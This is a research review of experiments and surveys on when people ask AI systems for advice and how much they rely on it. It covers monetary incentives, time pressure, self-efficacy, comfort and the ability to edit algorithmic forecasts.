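Putting money at stake made people ask for advice less often. In Study 2, requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, they fell from 5.27 to 4.53.

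Fewer requests explain only part of the improvement in accuracy. If people who skipped the advice had done as well as people without AI, and people who saw it had followed it as much as before, accuracy would have risen to about 13% in both studies. It rose to 17% in Study 2 and 16% in Study 3. The rest of the improvement probably came from people rejecting advice they had requested. This calculation underestimates the effect of asking less often if people skipped the advice mainly on questions they could answer themselves.

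Everyone in Study 4 saw the advice, yet putting money at stake still doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%. Incentives therefore changed how people used advice they had seen. If people who rejected the advice did as well as people without AI, incentives must have led people to reject it on roughly an additional third of the questions. This is an estimate because Marcoccia and colleagues inferred reliance from accuracy. They did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere.

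The incentive had a far smaller effect than access to AI. In Study 3, it raised the rate of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among people with AI, compared with 41% among people without it. Under the payment rule, the average person with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it lost about 3 cents. The basic payment for taking part was only £0.30.

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that incentives would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when AI was available. They found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies.

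### Right and wrong answers to puzzles

The film advice was almost always wrong, so those experiments can't show whether people follow good advice more than bad. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) randomly varied the quality of the advice. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

Their three main experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation in both cases.

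In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on 54% of the puzzles it got right and 53% of those it got wrong. After consulting it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Accuracy was 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was available and right, and 32% when it was available and wrong.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle did not make people rely more on the AI. With the limit, they consulted it on 50% of puzzles and followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 54% and 75% when they had unlimited time. This counts against a simple version of the view, in which people turn to AI whenever thinking for themselves becomes harder.

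In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they were more selective rather than more reluctant to use the AI in general. The design can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback, which could have taught people that the chatbot was unreliable. In that case, the circumstances would have worked by changing people's opinion of the AI.

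After the puzzles, participants completed short questionnaires and an intelligence test. For the first experiment, Shaw and Nave report odds ratios for how each trait was related to consulting the chatbot and to following its advice. An odds ratio above 1 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the trait were more likely to consult the chatbot or to follow its advice.

| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Following its answer |
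|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 (wrong answers) |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | 0.65 | 0.74, not significant |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70, p = .062 | 0.23 (wrong answers) |
| Need for definite answers | 0.96, not significant | 2.11 |

An odds ratio of 1.64 raises a 54% chance of consulting the chatbot to about 66%, and an odds ratio of 3.47 raises an 80% chance of following a wrong answer to about 93%. Trust in AI also predicted both behaviours in the second experiment, but enjoyment of effortful thinking and fluid intelligence did not clearly predict either.

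This result differs from that of the event-planning study, where no attitude reliably predicted reliance. Shaw and Nave measured trust with three questions instead of one, and puzzle answers are easier to classify as followed or rejected than dinner plans. However, participants in both studies gave their ratings after the task.

### Copying requested and assigned advice

The two event-planning studies seem to offer direct evidence on circumstances. When people saw advice they had requested, 53% of their plans were near-copies of it, compared with 25% when the researchers had assigned the advice. If asking for advice makes people more committed to using it, a request button could increase copying.

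Part of the gap could instead reflect who asks. In Study 1, people who wanted to write their own plans could decline the advice, but in Study 2 they saw it anyway and may have ignored it. People in Study 1 requested advice on 81% of events, and 53% of the plans they then wrote were near-copies. If the researchers had shown the advice on the other 19% of events too, and nobody had copied it there, the overall rate of near-copies would have been 43%, still well above the 25% in Study 2. If the two samples were otherwise alike, selection explains at most 10 of the 28 percentage points.

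The remaining 18 points or more may have causes other than asking. The advice differed in format and in how many steps it left out. Everyone in Study 2 had planned the first event alone and may have kept writing in their own way when the advice appeared. The studies also took place about six months apart.

Similarity scores may also have been higher in Study 1 regardless of how people used the advice. Of the plans written by people who had not seen any advice, 5% scored above 0.80 in Study 1, compared with 1% in Study 2.

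Researchers could narrow down the explanations by using the data from Colombatto and colleagues to compare only the second and third events of people who saw bullet points. That comparison would not rule out the missing steps or the first event planned alone as explanations. In the film experiments, which changed little besides the button, people who got advice automatically did not seem to follow it any less than people who could request it. Those experiments therefore give no sign that asking in itself increases reliance, though copying a one-line answer about a turtle is a different decision from submitting a whole plan.

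### Paying for advice

Charging for advice can make fewer people request it but make those who get it rely on it more. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked people to estimate the dates of events in US history and then offered them another participant's estimates. In the first experiment, 95% of 73 students accepted the advice when it was free, and 56% bought it when a set of 15 estimates cost $4. The average weight of advice was 0.46 for free advice and 0.72 for paid advice.

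The buyers gave free advice a weight of only about 0.41, which suggests that they were not simply people who rely more on advice in general. In a second experiment, 88 people received both free and paid advice whether they wanted it or not, and they gave the free advice a weight of 0.42 and the paid advice 0.62. In a third, people first said whether they wanted advice, knowing that a coin toss would decide whether they paid. Those who paid $1 gave the advice a weight of 0.51, and those who paid $2 gave it 0.65.

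Gino's explanation is the *sunk-cost effect*, the tendency to use something because one has already paid for it. In the third experiment, unlike in the event-planning study, participants rated the accuracy of the advice after reading it and before giving their final estimates. These ratings were almost unrelated to how much weight they gave the advice (r = 0.02). If that holds more widely, it counts against the view that people judge the advice they read and rely on it accordingly.

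These results need independent support. In May 2025, Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation into alleged data fraud, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino has denied committing fraud. According to The Harvard Crimson, the research blog Data Colada made accusations about four papers, all co-authored, so the single-author 2008 paper is not among them. Gino has posted no statement on Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, a page set up to document where the paper's data came from.

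Participants in a study by Pescetelli and colleagues also made more use of advice they had paid for. Gino cites two earlier experiments, by Sniezek and colleagues and by Patt and colleagues, in which paying in advance for expert advice increased its use, though people in those experiments may have taken the payment as a sign of quality. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly credible, but Gino's figures are a weak basis for judging its size.

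People do not always rely more on advice they would pay more for. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) let people buy stock price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts or peers. Participants were willing to pay the most for the algorithms' forecasts, which were no more accurate than the others, but they relied equally on the algorithms' and the experts' forecasts. Their opinion of the source seems to have had more effect on what they would pay than on how they used the advice.

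### Differences between people in the same setting

Attitudes could still matter even if circumstances had a large average effect. Suppose sceptical hosts copy 20% of an AI's dinner plan when they have to ask for it and 50% when it appears automatically, while enthusiastic hosts copy 40% and 70% respectively. The setting changes copying by 30 percentage points and attitude by only 20, but attitude predicts copying equally well in both settings.

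Circumstances can also hide the effect of attitudes by making almost everyone behave alike. When people in Studies 2 to 4 of the film experiments were offered AI and had no money at stake, they said "I don't know" on only 1% or 2% of questions, so no questionnaire could have predicted much about who would decline to answer.

Differences between people could matter more for requests for advice. In Study 2 of the film experiments, the incentive accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in how many times people asked. It reduced requests by half a question on average, but people facing the same payment rule typically differed from their group's average by about 1.6 questions. Some of that variation is chance, and nobody knows how much of the rest reflects attitudes to AI. A larger reward might have had a larger effect.

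Shaw and Nave's data allow a more direct comparison. Across their combined experiments, when people consulted the chatbot about a puzzle and received a wrong answer, they adopted it 73% of the time and rejected it in favour of the correct one 20% of the time. In these cases, a trust score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than correcting it by 4.36. Time pressure multiplied those odds by 3.19, and rewards with feedback multiplied them by 0.38 (equivalent to dividing them by about 2.6).

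On these estimates, a fairly ordinary difference in trust mattered at least as much as either change in circumstances. This comparison is limited because the effect of a reward depends on its size and the estimate for time pressure is very imprecise. Also, the time limit and the rewards were assigned at random, whereas people's trust may partly have resulted from using the chatbot. But in the second experiment, Shaw and Nave found no sign that time pressure changed the link between trust and either consulting the AI or following it.

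## What self-rated ability measures and whether it predicts AI use

People given the same advice button differ in how often they click it. In the event-planning study, people's ratings of their own event-planning ability were one of the two clear predictors of advice requests. These ratings measure task self-efficacy, which differs from actual planning skill and from AI self-efficacy, though studies of AI use often merge the three.

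Task self-efficacy and AI self-efficacy can have opposite effects on how often people ask AI for help. A host who is confident in their own planning sees little need for help, while a host who is confident in their skill with AI expects to get a useful answer quickly. If each point on the planning rating lowered the share of events on which people ask by 5 percentage points, and each point on the AI rating raised it by 5, then the share for a caterer who rates their planning 6 and their AI skill 2 would be 40 percentage points lower than for an office worker with the reverse ratings. Averaging the two ratings into one "confidence" score would give both people a 4 and hide this difference.

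Liu and Hou (2026), in *Problematic reliance on generative AI among university students*, also distinguish academic self-efficacy, a student's confidence in their academic ability, from self-efficacy in using generative AI, the belief that they can write prompts, judge the output and work it into an assignment.

Skill could make people ask AI for advice less often and use the advice better. A caterer has less to gain from an AI's dinner plan than a beginner does, but is more likely to notice that the plan leaves out the invitations. Self-ratings would show these effects only if they closely match actual skill.

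### The AI Self-Efficacy Scale

Wang and Chuang developed a four-part, 22-item questionnaire in *Artificial intelligence self-efficacy*. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example statement from each part. People rate the statements from 1 to 7.

| Part | Example | Closest question in the event-planning study |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | "I find that AI technologies/products are helpful for learning" | Accuracy and helpfulness of AI in general |
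| Anthropomorphic interaction (how humanlike AI seems) | "I think the interactive process of AI technologies/products is very vivid" | None |
| Comfort with AI | "When interacting with AI technologies/products, I feel very relaxed" | Comfort relying on AI |
| Technological skills | "AI technologies/products jargon does not baffle me" | Working with AI |

Only the last of these four examples is clearly about a person's own ability. Someone could get a high total because they find AI helpful and relaxing, without being confident that they can use it well. A researcher who used only the total could not tell whether people's beliefs about the AI or about themselves predicted requests.

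Surveys have found both positive and negative correlations between AI self-efficacy and reported use. Among 400 undergraduates at a university in southwest China, Wu and colleagues found that those with higher self-efficacy scores reported less dependence on AI (r = −0.49), measured with statements such as "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first". In Liu and Hou's survey of 242 students, those who felt more able to use generative AI reported more problematic reliance, such as finding it hard to limit their use (r = 0.32). In *Adaptation and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy Scale*, Baltacı and Ersöz (2026) tested a Turkish version of the scale and found a weak negative correlation with AI use.

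The surveys' results may differ partly because the surveys define AI self-efficacy differently. Liu and Hou asked only three questions about it, while Wu and colleagues used a full 22-item scale. Capable users may also use AI more and feel more in control of it, which would raise their scores on some dependence questions and lower them on others. None of the three surveys observed people requesting advice or relying on it.

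The event-planning study was poorly suited to testing whether people's belief in their own AI skill makes help seem easier to get, because participants did not have to write prompts.

### How well self-ratings track skill

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with measures such as test scores, grades and supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, and the averages of the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

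A correlation of 0.29 means that self-ratings account for about 8% of the variation in measured performance. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, someone whose self-rating is in the top half has about a 59% chance of performing in the top half, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

| Ability | Correlation | Chance that a top-half self-rating is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal skills | 0.09 | 53% |
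| Memory | 0.15 | 55% |
| Average of the 22 meta-analyses | 0.29 | 59% |
| Intelligence | 0.33 | 61% |
| Language competence | 0.63 | 72% |

Self-ratings correlated more strongly with performance when people rated a specific ability and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored. The event planners answered a broad question about a complex task that is hard to score objectively. Many people have hosted a dinner, but few have organised an office open house to attract job candidates. Their self-ratings are therefore probably a fairly weak guide to planning skill.

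These correlations show whether better performers rate themselves higher, but not whether people rate themselves too highly. If every host rated their planning two points higher than it deserved, the correlation would be unchanged. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) review research on whether self-ratings are too favourable or too harsh overall. If everyone overrates their planning, people in general will ask for too little advice, whereas if ratings don't track skill, the people who ask won't be the ones who most need help.

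### Plan quality and the missing steps

The event-planning study allows a partial check on whether confident people planned better. Colombatto and colleagues used GPT-4 to score each plan in two ways. The completeness score counted how many steps from a model plan appeared in the participant's plan. The second score measured whether the plan explicitly mentioned the steps that the researchers had deleted from the AI's advice.

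| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (people chose): model steps covered | 27% | 55% |
| Study 1: plans that included the deleted step | 30% | 15% |
| Study 2 (random assignment): model steps covered | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| Study 2: deleted steps included | 25% | 18% |

In both studies, plans written with advice were more complete but more often left out what the advice left out. Study 2 assigned advice at random, so its differences of 12 and 7 percentage points are good estimates of the advice's effect. In Study 1, people chose whether to ask for advice, so the 28-point gap in completeness also reflects differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

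People who declined advice in Study 1 covered far fewer steps than people who had no access to it in Study 2 (27% compared with 43.5%). The two samples could differ in other ways, but this gap is much too large to be chance. If people declined advice because they were good planners, they should have written better plans than an unselected group. Perhaps those who skipped the advice wrote short plans because they wanted to finish quickly.

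The completeness score has two limits that would make advice look more useful than it was. It rewards coverage, so a short plan that suited the guests perfectly would score badly. GPT-4 scored the plans and had also written the advice, so it may have detected a step more easily in its original wording than in a participant's own words.

### Self-confidence and plan quality

Colombatto and colleagues related these scores to the confidence people reported just before each event, not to the end-of-study rating of planning ability. In Study 1, among people who declined advice, self-confidence one standard deviation higher was associated with covering 2.1 percentage points more of the model steps. The 95% confidence interval (−1.8 to 6.0) includes zero, so there may have been no link. Among people who asked for advice, higher self-confidence was associated with covering 2.0 points fewer (interval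 0.4 to 3.5 fewer).

The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = .046). Colombatto and colleagues take it as a sign that having the AI's output disrupts people's insight into their own performance. But confident people copied less of the advice, which was long and detailed, so anyone who replaced part of it with their own shorter text would lose points for completeness even if they judged their own ability accurately.

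In Study 2, people's plans were about three percentage points more complete for each standard deviation increase in confidence (p = .030). The researchers found no clear sign that advice changed this link (p = .154). They suggest that insight suffers when people decide to rely on AI, not when they only see its advice. That is possible, but p values of .046 in one study and .154 in the other are weak evidence that the studies differ. People in Study 2 also copied less, so confident people would have lost fewer points by editing the advice.

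Confidence was unrelated to including the deleted step in Study 1. In Study 2, more confident people included more of the three deleted steps, by about five percentage points per standard deviation of confidence (p = .002), and the link did not clearly depend on whether they had seen the advice. In their general discussion, Colombatto and colleagues write that self-confidence did not predict including the deleted steps. They contrast this with a 2025 survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, in which workers who were more confident in a task reported thinking more critically about AI output. However, their Study 2 result fits that survey better than they suggest.

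The links were weak even in Study 2. The test statistics correspond to partial correlations of roughly 0.09 for completeness and 0.12 for the deleted steps, well below Zell and Krizan's average of 0.29. A single plan is a noisy measure of skill, so the true link is probably somewhat stronger, but confidence before an event still only weakly predicts how complete the plan will be.

### Requests for help with food facts

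Another experiment measured self-rated ability before the task, so using the AI during the task could not have changed the ratings. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers from 69 countries to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could click to see ChatGPT's verdict and then click again for its explanation. The researchers had prepared these responses in advance so that six of the ten verdicts were right and four were wrong.

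People asked for the verdict on 30% of statements. The odds of asking were about 1.8 times as high among people who rated their nutrition knowledge as average as among those who rated it above average. They were also about 1.3 times as high among people who thought conversational AI was usually or always correct. This is close to the result for requests in the event-planning study, although here the task was different and people gave their ratings first. However, people who rated their knowledge below average did not ask more than those who rated it average, so the main difference was between people who rated their knowledge above average and everyone else.

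Mei and colleagues were mainly interested in how people habitually make decisions. They used an established questionnaire to measure three patterns:

- *vigilance*, a thorough search for information before deciding;
- *hypervigilance*, hurried and anxious decision-making;
- *buckpassing*, leaving decisions to others, with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me".

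People with high buckpassing scores looked at the AI's verdict on 33% of statements, compared with 25% for people with low scores. The link weakened slightly and narrowly missed significance (p = .06) once the analysis included age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI. Neither vigilance nor hypervigilance predicted how often people looked at the verdict.

The patterns were also related to how long people spent on an explanation before answering, which was 14 seconds on average. People one standard deviation above the mean on buckpassing spent about 2.4 seconds less than people one standard deviation below it. For vigilance, the higher scorers spent longer, by about the same amount. A tendency to ask for advice and a tendency to examine it closely may therefore be separate traits.

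The experiment measured requests for advice directly but reliance only by self-report. After the task, 20% of people with high buckpassing scores said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% of people with low scores. Someone who never looked at the AI's verdict presumably reported little reliance, so this question doesn't separate asking for advice from following it. The experiment included a button for accepting the AI's verdict, but hardly anyone pressed it.

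### Creative self-efficacy and changes of mind

*Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making* (Francis Xavier, Hughes and Korunka, 2026) examines *creative self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can come up with original ideas and solutions. The researchers gave sales figures for four products to 549 professionals in the United Kingdom and asked them to allocate a marketing budget. Everyone then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their allocation. The researchers expected people with more creative self-efficacy to revise less.

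Only 28% of participants changed their allocation, and creative self-efficacy did not predict who did (p = .234). But creative self-efficacy interacted with *mindfulness*, the tendency to pay attention to the present moment (p = .034). More mindful people seemed more likely to change their allocation if their creative self-efficacy was low and less likely if it was high, but neither trend was significant when the researchers split the sample into two groups.

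The interaction is doubtful for another reason. The paper describes the outcome as a yes-or-no choice, but reports a deviance (a measure of how badly a model fits the data) of 862 for the model without the interaction. With 156 of 549 people revising, even a model with no predictors would have a deviance of only about 655. The reported figure is close to the value expected from a model with three outcomes (no change, an increase and a decrease), so it is unclear which kind of revision the interaction describes. The data are public, so other researchers could check this.

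The experiment showed participants the recommendation without their asking for it, so it did not measure who asks for advice. It also did not measure reliance, because it counted participants as having revised whether they adopted the recommendation or moved away from it. Creative self-efficacy may also be too general to predict decisions about a budget. In *Self-perceptions of creativity do not always reflect actual creative performance* (2014), people's ratings of their creativity on particular tasks correlated with their performance on those tasks, but their general creative self-efficacy did not.

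### Programming students

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, had 50 University of Florida undergraduates solve 14 Python programming problems. An AI assistant recommended a solution to each problem. Eight recommendations were sound and six contained deliberate errors. Because students received the recommendations whether or not they wanted them, the study measured how much they relied on AI advice but not whether they would ask for it.

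Before the task, students rated their confidence in programming, their programming knowledge and their *need for cognition* (their tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking). The table shows how each rating correlates with appropriate reliance and with under-reliance (rejecting sound advice).

| Rating before the task | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Programming self-efficacy | 0.33 | −0.31 |
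| Programming knowledge | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Need for cognition | 0.37 | −0.31 |

Confident students rejected less of the sound advice, whereas confident event planners kept less of the AI's plan. Confidence may partly reflect skill, which would help explain the difference. A good programmer recognises correct code and accepts it, often because they would have written similar code themselves, while a good host can write a sound dinner plan that looks nothing like the AI's and so may keep less of the AI's version.

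None of the ratings students gave before the task significantly predicted over-reliance, including their general trust in AI and their self-rated knowledge of how to use it. With only 50 students, though, the study had a more than 40% chance of missing a true correlation of 0.3. Pitts and colleagues also measured programming knowledge by self-report instead of a test, and did not check whether each rating predicted anything beyond the others. Students who rated their programming ability highly used advice better, but the results do not show whether real skill, confidence or enjoyment of thinking explains this.

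Evidence on need for cognition is mixed elsewhere too. Higher need for cognition was clearly associated with less chatbot use in one of Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, but not in the other or in Yu and colleagues' study. In Liu and Hou's survey, students with higher need for cognition found AI more useful and reported slightly more problematic reliance on it (r = 0.30). People who enjoy thinking may avoid AI when it would do the thinking for them but welcome it when it gives them more to think about, in which case the trait would have no consistent effect on requests.

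### Whether people who ask less are right

People who ask for advice less because they consider themselves good planners are right to do so if advice would improve their plans less than other people's. Study 2 provides the best evidence on this because it used random assignment. Advice raised completeness by 12 percentage points on average, with no clear sign that it helped confident people less, though the study could have missed a modest difference. In Study 1, the gap in completeness between people who asked and people who declined shrank by four points for each standard deviation of self-confidence. If the benefit of advice shrank at the same rate, someone two standard deviations above average in self-confidence would still gain about four points.

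The missing steps are a reason not to ask for advice. For a plan of 20 steps, the length used as an example in one of the researchers' scoring instructions, advice added about 2.4 steps on average but reduced the number of the three deleted steps that people included by about 0.2. On these figures, people who declined advice would have been right only if a deleted step mattered about twelve times as much as an ordinary one. Some deleted steps might have mattered that much, such as reserving a campsite, without which there may be no camping trip. Choosing music for the dinner, another deleted step, seems less important.

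Most people who turned down advice in the event-planning study could therefore probably have written more complete plans with it. Turning it down was usually a mistake for anyone trying to win the prize for completeness, but not necessarily for someone who wanted a short plan of their own.

In the food experiment, by contrast, the AI's verdicts were right on 60% of statements, and participants, who mostly answered without looking at them, were right on 70%. Someone who always followed the AI would have done worse than the average participant, so people who rarely asked it lost little accuracy and may have gained some.

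Whether it is wise to ask less therefore depends heavily on how good the AI is at the task, which people cannot learn by rating their own ability. A caterer who has compared a dozen of their own menus with an AI's and found their own better has a sound reason to stop asking. The event planners and the people judging food facts could not make such a comparison before they chose.

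## Whether comfort, control and effort add anything

In the event-planning study, none of the ratings of comfort, control or effort uniquely predicted requests for advice or reliance on it. There are good reasons to expect all three to matter. People can't judge an AI's advice before they ask for it, but they may already know how they feel about using AI. Someone who is uneasy about relying on it may avoid it. Someone who can change its suggestions may be readier to accept them, and someone who finds it awkward to use may decide that planning the dinner alone is less trouble.

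### The technology acceptance model

Researchers often explain why people take up new software with the *technology acceptance model*, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. It starts from *perceived usefulness*, the belief that a tool improves one's performance, and *perceived ease of use*, the belief that using it takes little effort. These beliefs shape people's attitude to the tool and their intention to use it, and the intention leads to use. Ease of use also makes a tool seem more useful, since people get less done with software they struggle to use.

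In the event-planning study, the rating of how much the AI had helped is similar to perceived usefulness, and the ratings of difficulty and effort are similar to ease of use. Only the rating of help predicted requests. The model can explain this if ease affects requests only through usefulness. Suppose each extra point of ease raises a host's rating of usefulness by half a point, and each point of usefulness raises the share of events on which the host asks the AI by 10 percentage points. Making the AI two points easier to use would then raise requests by 10 percentage points. But in a regression that includes usefulness, the coefficient for ease would be zero, because ease makes no difference among hosts who find the AI equally useful.

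The model covers only whether people use a technology. Davis developed it for office software such as email, which gives no advice to follow or reject. The model therefore gives a reason to expect ease of use to affect requests for advice, but no clear prediction about reliance on that advice.

### Surveys of intention and dependence

Surveys based on this model and similar ones rarely measure people's requests to AI. Li, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Understanding the usefulness–risk paradox in AI writing tool adoption*, surveyed 518 Chinese undergraduates who used AI for writing in a second language. Students who were more confident with AI found the tools easier to use and more useful. Those with a more positive attitude scored much higher on "behavioural engagement", which combines intention to keep using the tools with self-reported current use. Because the survey included only users, it can't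 show how people who ask AI for help differ from people who don't.

A conference abstract from April 2026, *Investigating the Drivers of Generative AI Help-Seeking*, reports weaker results from 1,015 students in US higher education. The researchers measured students' intention to seek *instrumental* help, such as an explanation that lets a student solve the problem, and *executive* help, such as a finished answer. They found no significant path to either intention from students' attitudes, social norms or *perceived behavioural control*, the belief that one is able to do something. However, factors that overlap strongly are hard to separate even in a sample this large.

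Perceived behavioural control also differs from the feeling of control that the event planners rated. A student may be certain they can get a chatbot to write an essay and still feel no control over the essay's argument. Students' intentions to ask for help can also differ from what they do. A student who plans to request explanations may request finished answers the night before a deadline, or nothing at all.

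Self-reported dependence is an even less direct measure of whether people ask AI for advice or rely on it. Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026), in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, showed 546 people the same AI conversation, telling some that it contained made-up information and others that it was accurate. The first group thought the AI's errors were harder to control and scored lower on dependence. People who thought errors were easier to control tended to score higher on dependence.

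Dependence here meant using AI to escape personal problems, struggling to cut down, feeling uneasy without access, and having trouble at work or in studies as a result. A host could paste in every AI menu without having any of these problems. A label on one conversation also lowered the dependence scores, which is odd because it can't have changed how hard people had found it to cut down in the past. The scores probably reflect people's opinion of AI at that moment as well as any lasting problem.

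### Comfort and overlapping ratings

Colombatto and colleagues' comfort question was a poor match for the task because it concerned "important tasks or decisions". A host who would never let an AI choose a medical treatment might still ask it for a dinner menu. Even so, people who were more comfortable asked for advice more often, but this association disappeared when the regression controlled for their beliefs about their own ability and the AI's.

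Correlations show how much overlap this takes. Suppose comfort correlates with requests at 0.30, perceived helpfulness correlates with requests at 0.40, and the two ratings correlate with each other at 0.75. With both ratings in the regression, and everything measured in standard deviations, the coefficients are:

comfort = (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0

helpfulness = (0.40 − 0.30 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.40

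If comfort were related to requests only because comfortable people also find AI helpful, its correlation with requests would be 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. Its correlation is in fact 0.30, so comfort's estimated separate contribution is zero. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval for that contribution would run from about −0.19 to 0.19, around one and a half times as wide as it would be if comfort and helpfulness didn't overlap, so the study could easily miss a modest contribution.

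Even a coefficient of exactly zero would not show that comfort has no effect. Comfort may lead people to see AI as helpful and therefore to ask it for advice, just as ease of use has an indirect effect in the technology acceptance model. Or comfortable people may ask more often, get help, and then rate the AI as helpful. In that case, including perceived helpfulness in the regression could hide a real effect of comfort.

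Some evidence suggests that unease does not keep people away from AI. In the survey by Li and colleagues, students who found AI writing tools more useful also saw more risk in them, including risks to privacy and academic integrity. Perceived risk had no significant link with their attitude to the tools. People can apparently worry about AI and still like using it, but the survey covered only existing users, so it left out anyone whose worries had kept them from using the tools at all.

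The effects of comfort on requests and on reliance are therefore untested, and the event-planning study did not detect a link between comfort and reliance. A test would have to change people's comfort without changing how good the AI seems. For example, researchers could promise a random half of the hosts that their guests will never find out who planned the dinner.

### Changing an algorithm's forecasts

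Control has better evidence because researchers can vary how much of it people have. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict 20 high-school students' rankings on a maths test, from 0 to 100. Participants first chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. The researchers randomly varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

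| Changes allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: none | 32% | – |
| Study 1: up to 10 points on each forecast | 76% | 4.7 points |
| Study 1: any change, on 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 points |
| Study 2: none | 47% | – |
| Study 2: up to 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |
| Study 2: up to 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| Study 2: up to 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |

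Study 1 had 288 participants and Study 2 had 816. Letting participants change the model's forecasts raised the share who chose the model by 21 to 44 percentage points. The size of the change allowed made no detectable difference to this choice, although the data are also consistent with a true gap of up to about 12 percentage points between the limits of 10 and 2.

People who chose the model when they could not change its forecasts were asking for advice and relying on it in one act, like the plant operators who switched on an automatic controller. They agreed to accept all 20 forecasts before seeing any, whereas an event planner who clicked the button could still ignore the advice. Some of those who refused the fixed model might have been happy to look at its forecasts first.

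Study 3 gives a cleaner measure of reliance, because Dietvorst and colleagues gave all 818 participants the model's forecasts for the first ten students, with no option to decline them. People who could change the forecasts freely ended up further from the model than people who could change them by at most 10 points. Part of this difference is automatic, since a limit rules out large changes. It still shows how control could make people readier to take advice while also giving them more room to depart from it. People were about as satisfied with the limit as without it.

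In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) replicated the main result with forecasts of hourly bicycle rentals. Of the participants who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% of those who had to accept the forecasts unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 9 to 37 percentage points. The researchers also showed some participants charts of how the model worked, and 64% of them chose it, compared with 60% of the others. That difference was not significant, so being able to change the forecasts seems to have mattered more than understanding them.

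Control has a smaller effect on which adviser people choose. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it (p = .01). That p value is about what one would get by treating each person's four choices as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. Everyone received a recommendation, so the experiment did not measure whether people wanted one.

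These experiments suggest why control added nothing in the event-planning study. Every participant could rewrite or delete any part of the advice, so even those who cared most about being able to change it had no reason to decline it. Nobody could edit the question to the AI. Everyone therefore had the same control, and the ratings measured differences in how they felt about it. If a limit of 2 points attracts nearly as many people as a limit of 10, small differences in how free people feel may not matter much once they have some freedom.

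### Control over generative AI

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) varied how much control people had over a generative AI. The 243 participants played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips. In each game the same AI offered a different kind of help, and players decided on each turn whether to use it.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
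| What the AI did | Suggested a move, which the player could change | Commented on a move the player had drafted | Made the move, which the player could not overrule |
| Players who preferred it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Players who used it for at least one offer | 72% | 62% | 65% |

The remaining 21% wanted none of the three. Players strongly preferred the Advisor to the Delegate, but they were only slightly more likely to use the Advisor than the Delegate when it was available. The two measures are not directly comparable, because players named one favourite but could use all three. Still, asking people how much control they want seems a poor way to predict whether they will ask for help.

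Control can't be the only reason for these preferences, since the Coach also left players in charge and was no more popular than the Delegate. The Coach required players to draft a move before it gave them any help. Time pressure also complicates the comparison, because the AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider the Advisor's or the Coach's suggestions.

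Zhu and colleagues argue that players with the Advisor or the Coach weakened the AI's proposals by changing or ignoring them. If so, control reduced reliance, as it did in the forecasting experiment. But accepted offers made with the Advisor's help created almost as much joint gain as those made by the Delegate (3.20 compared with 3.29), so players who took the Advisor's suggestions do not seem to have made them much worse.

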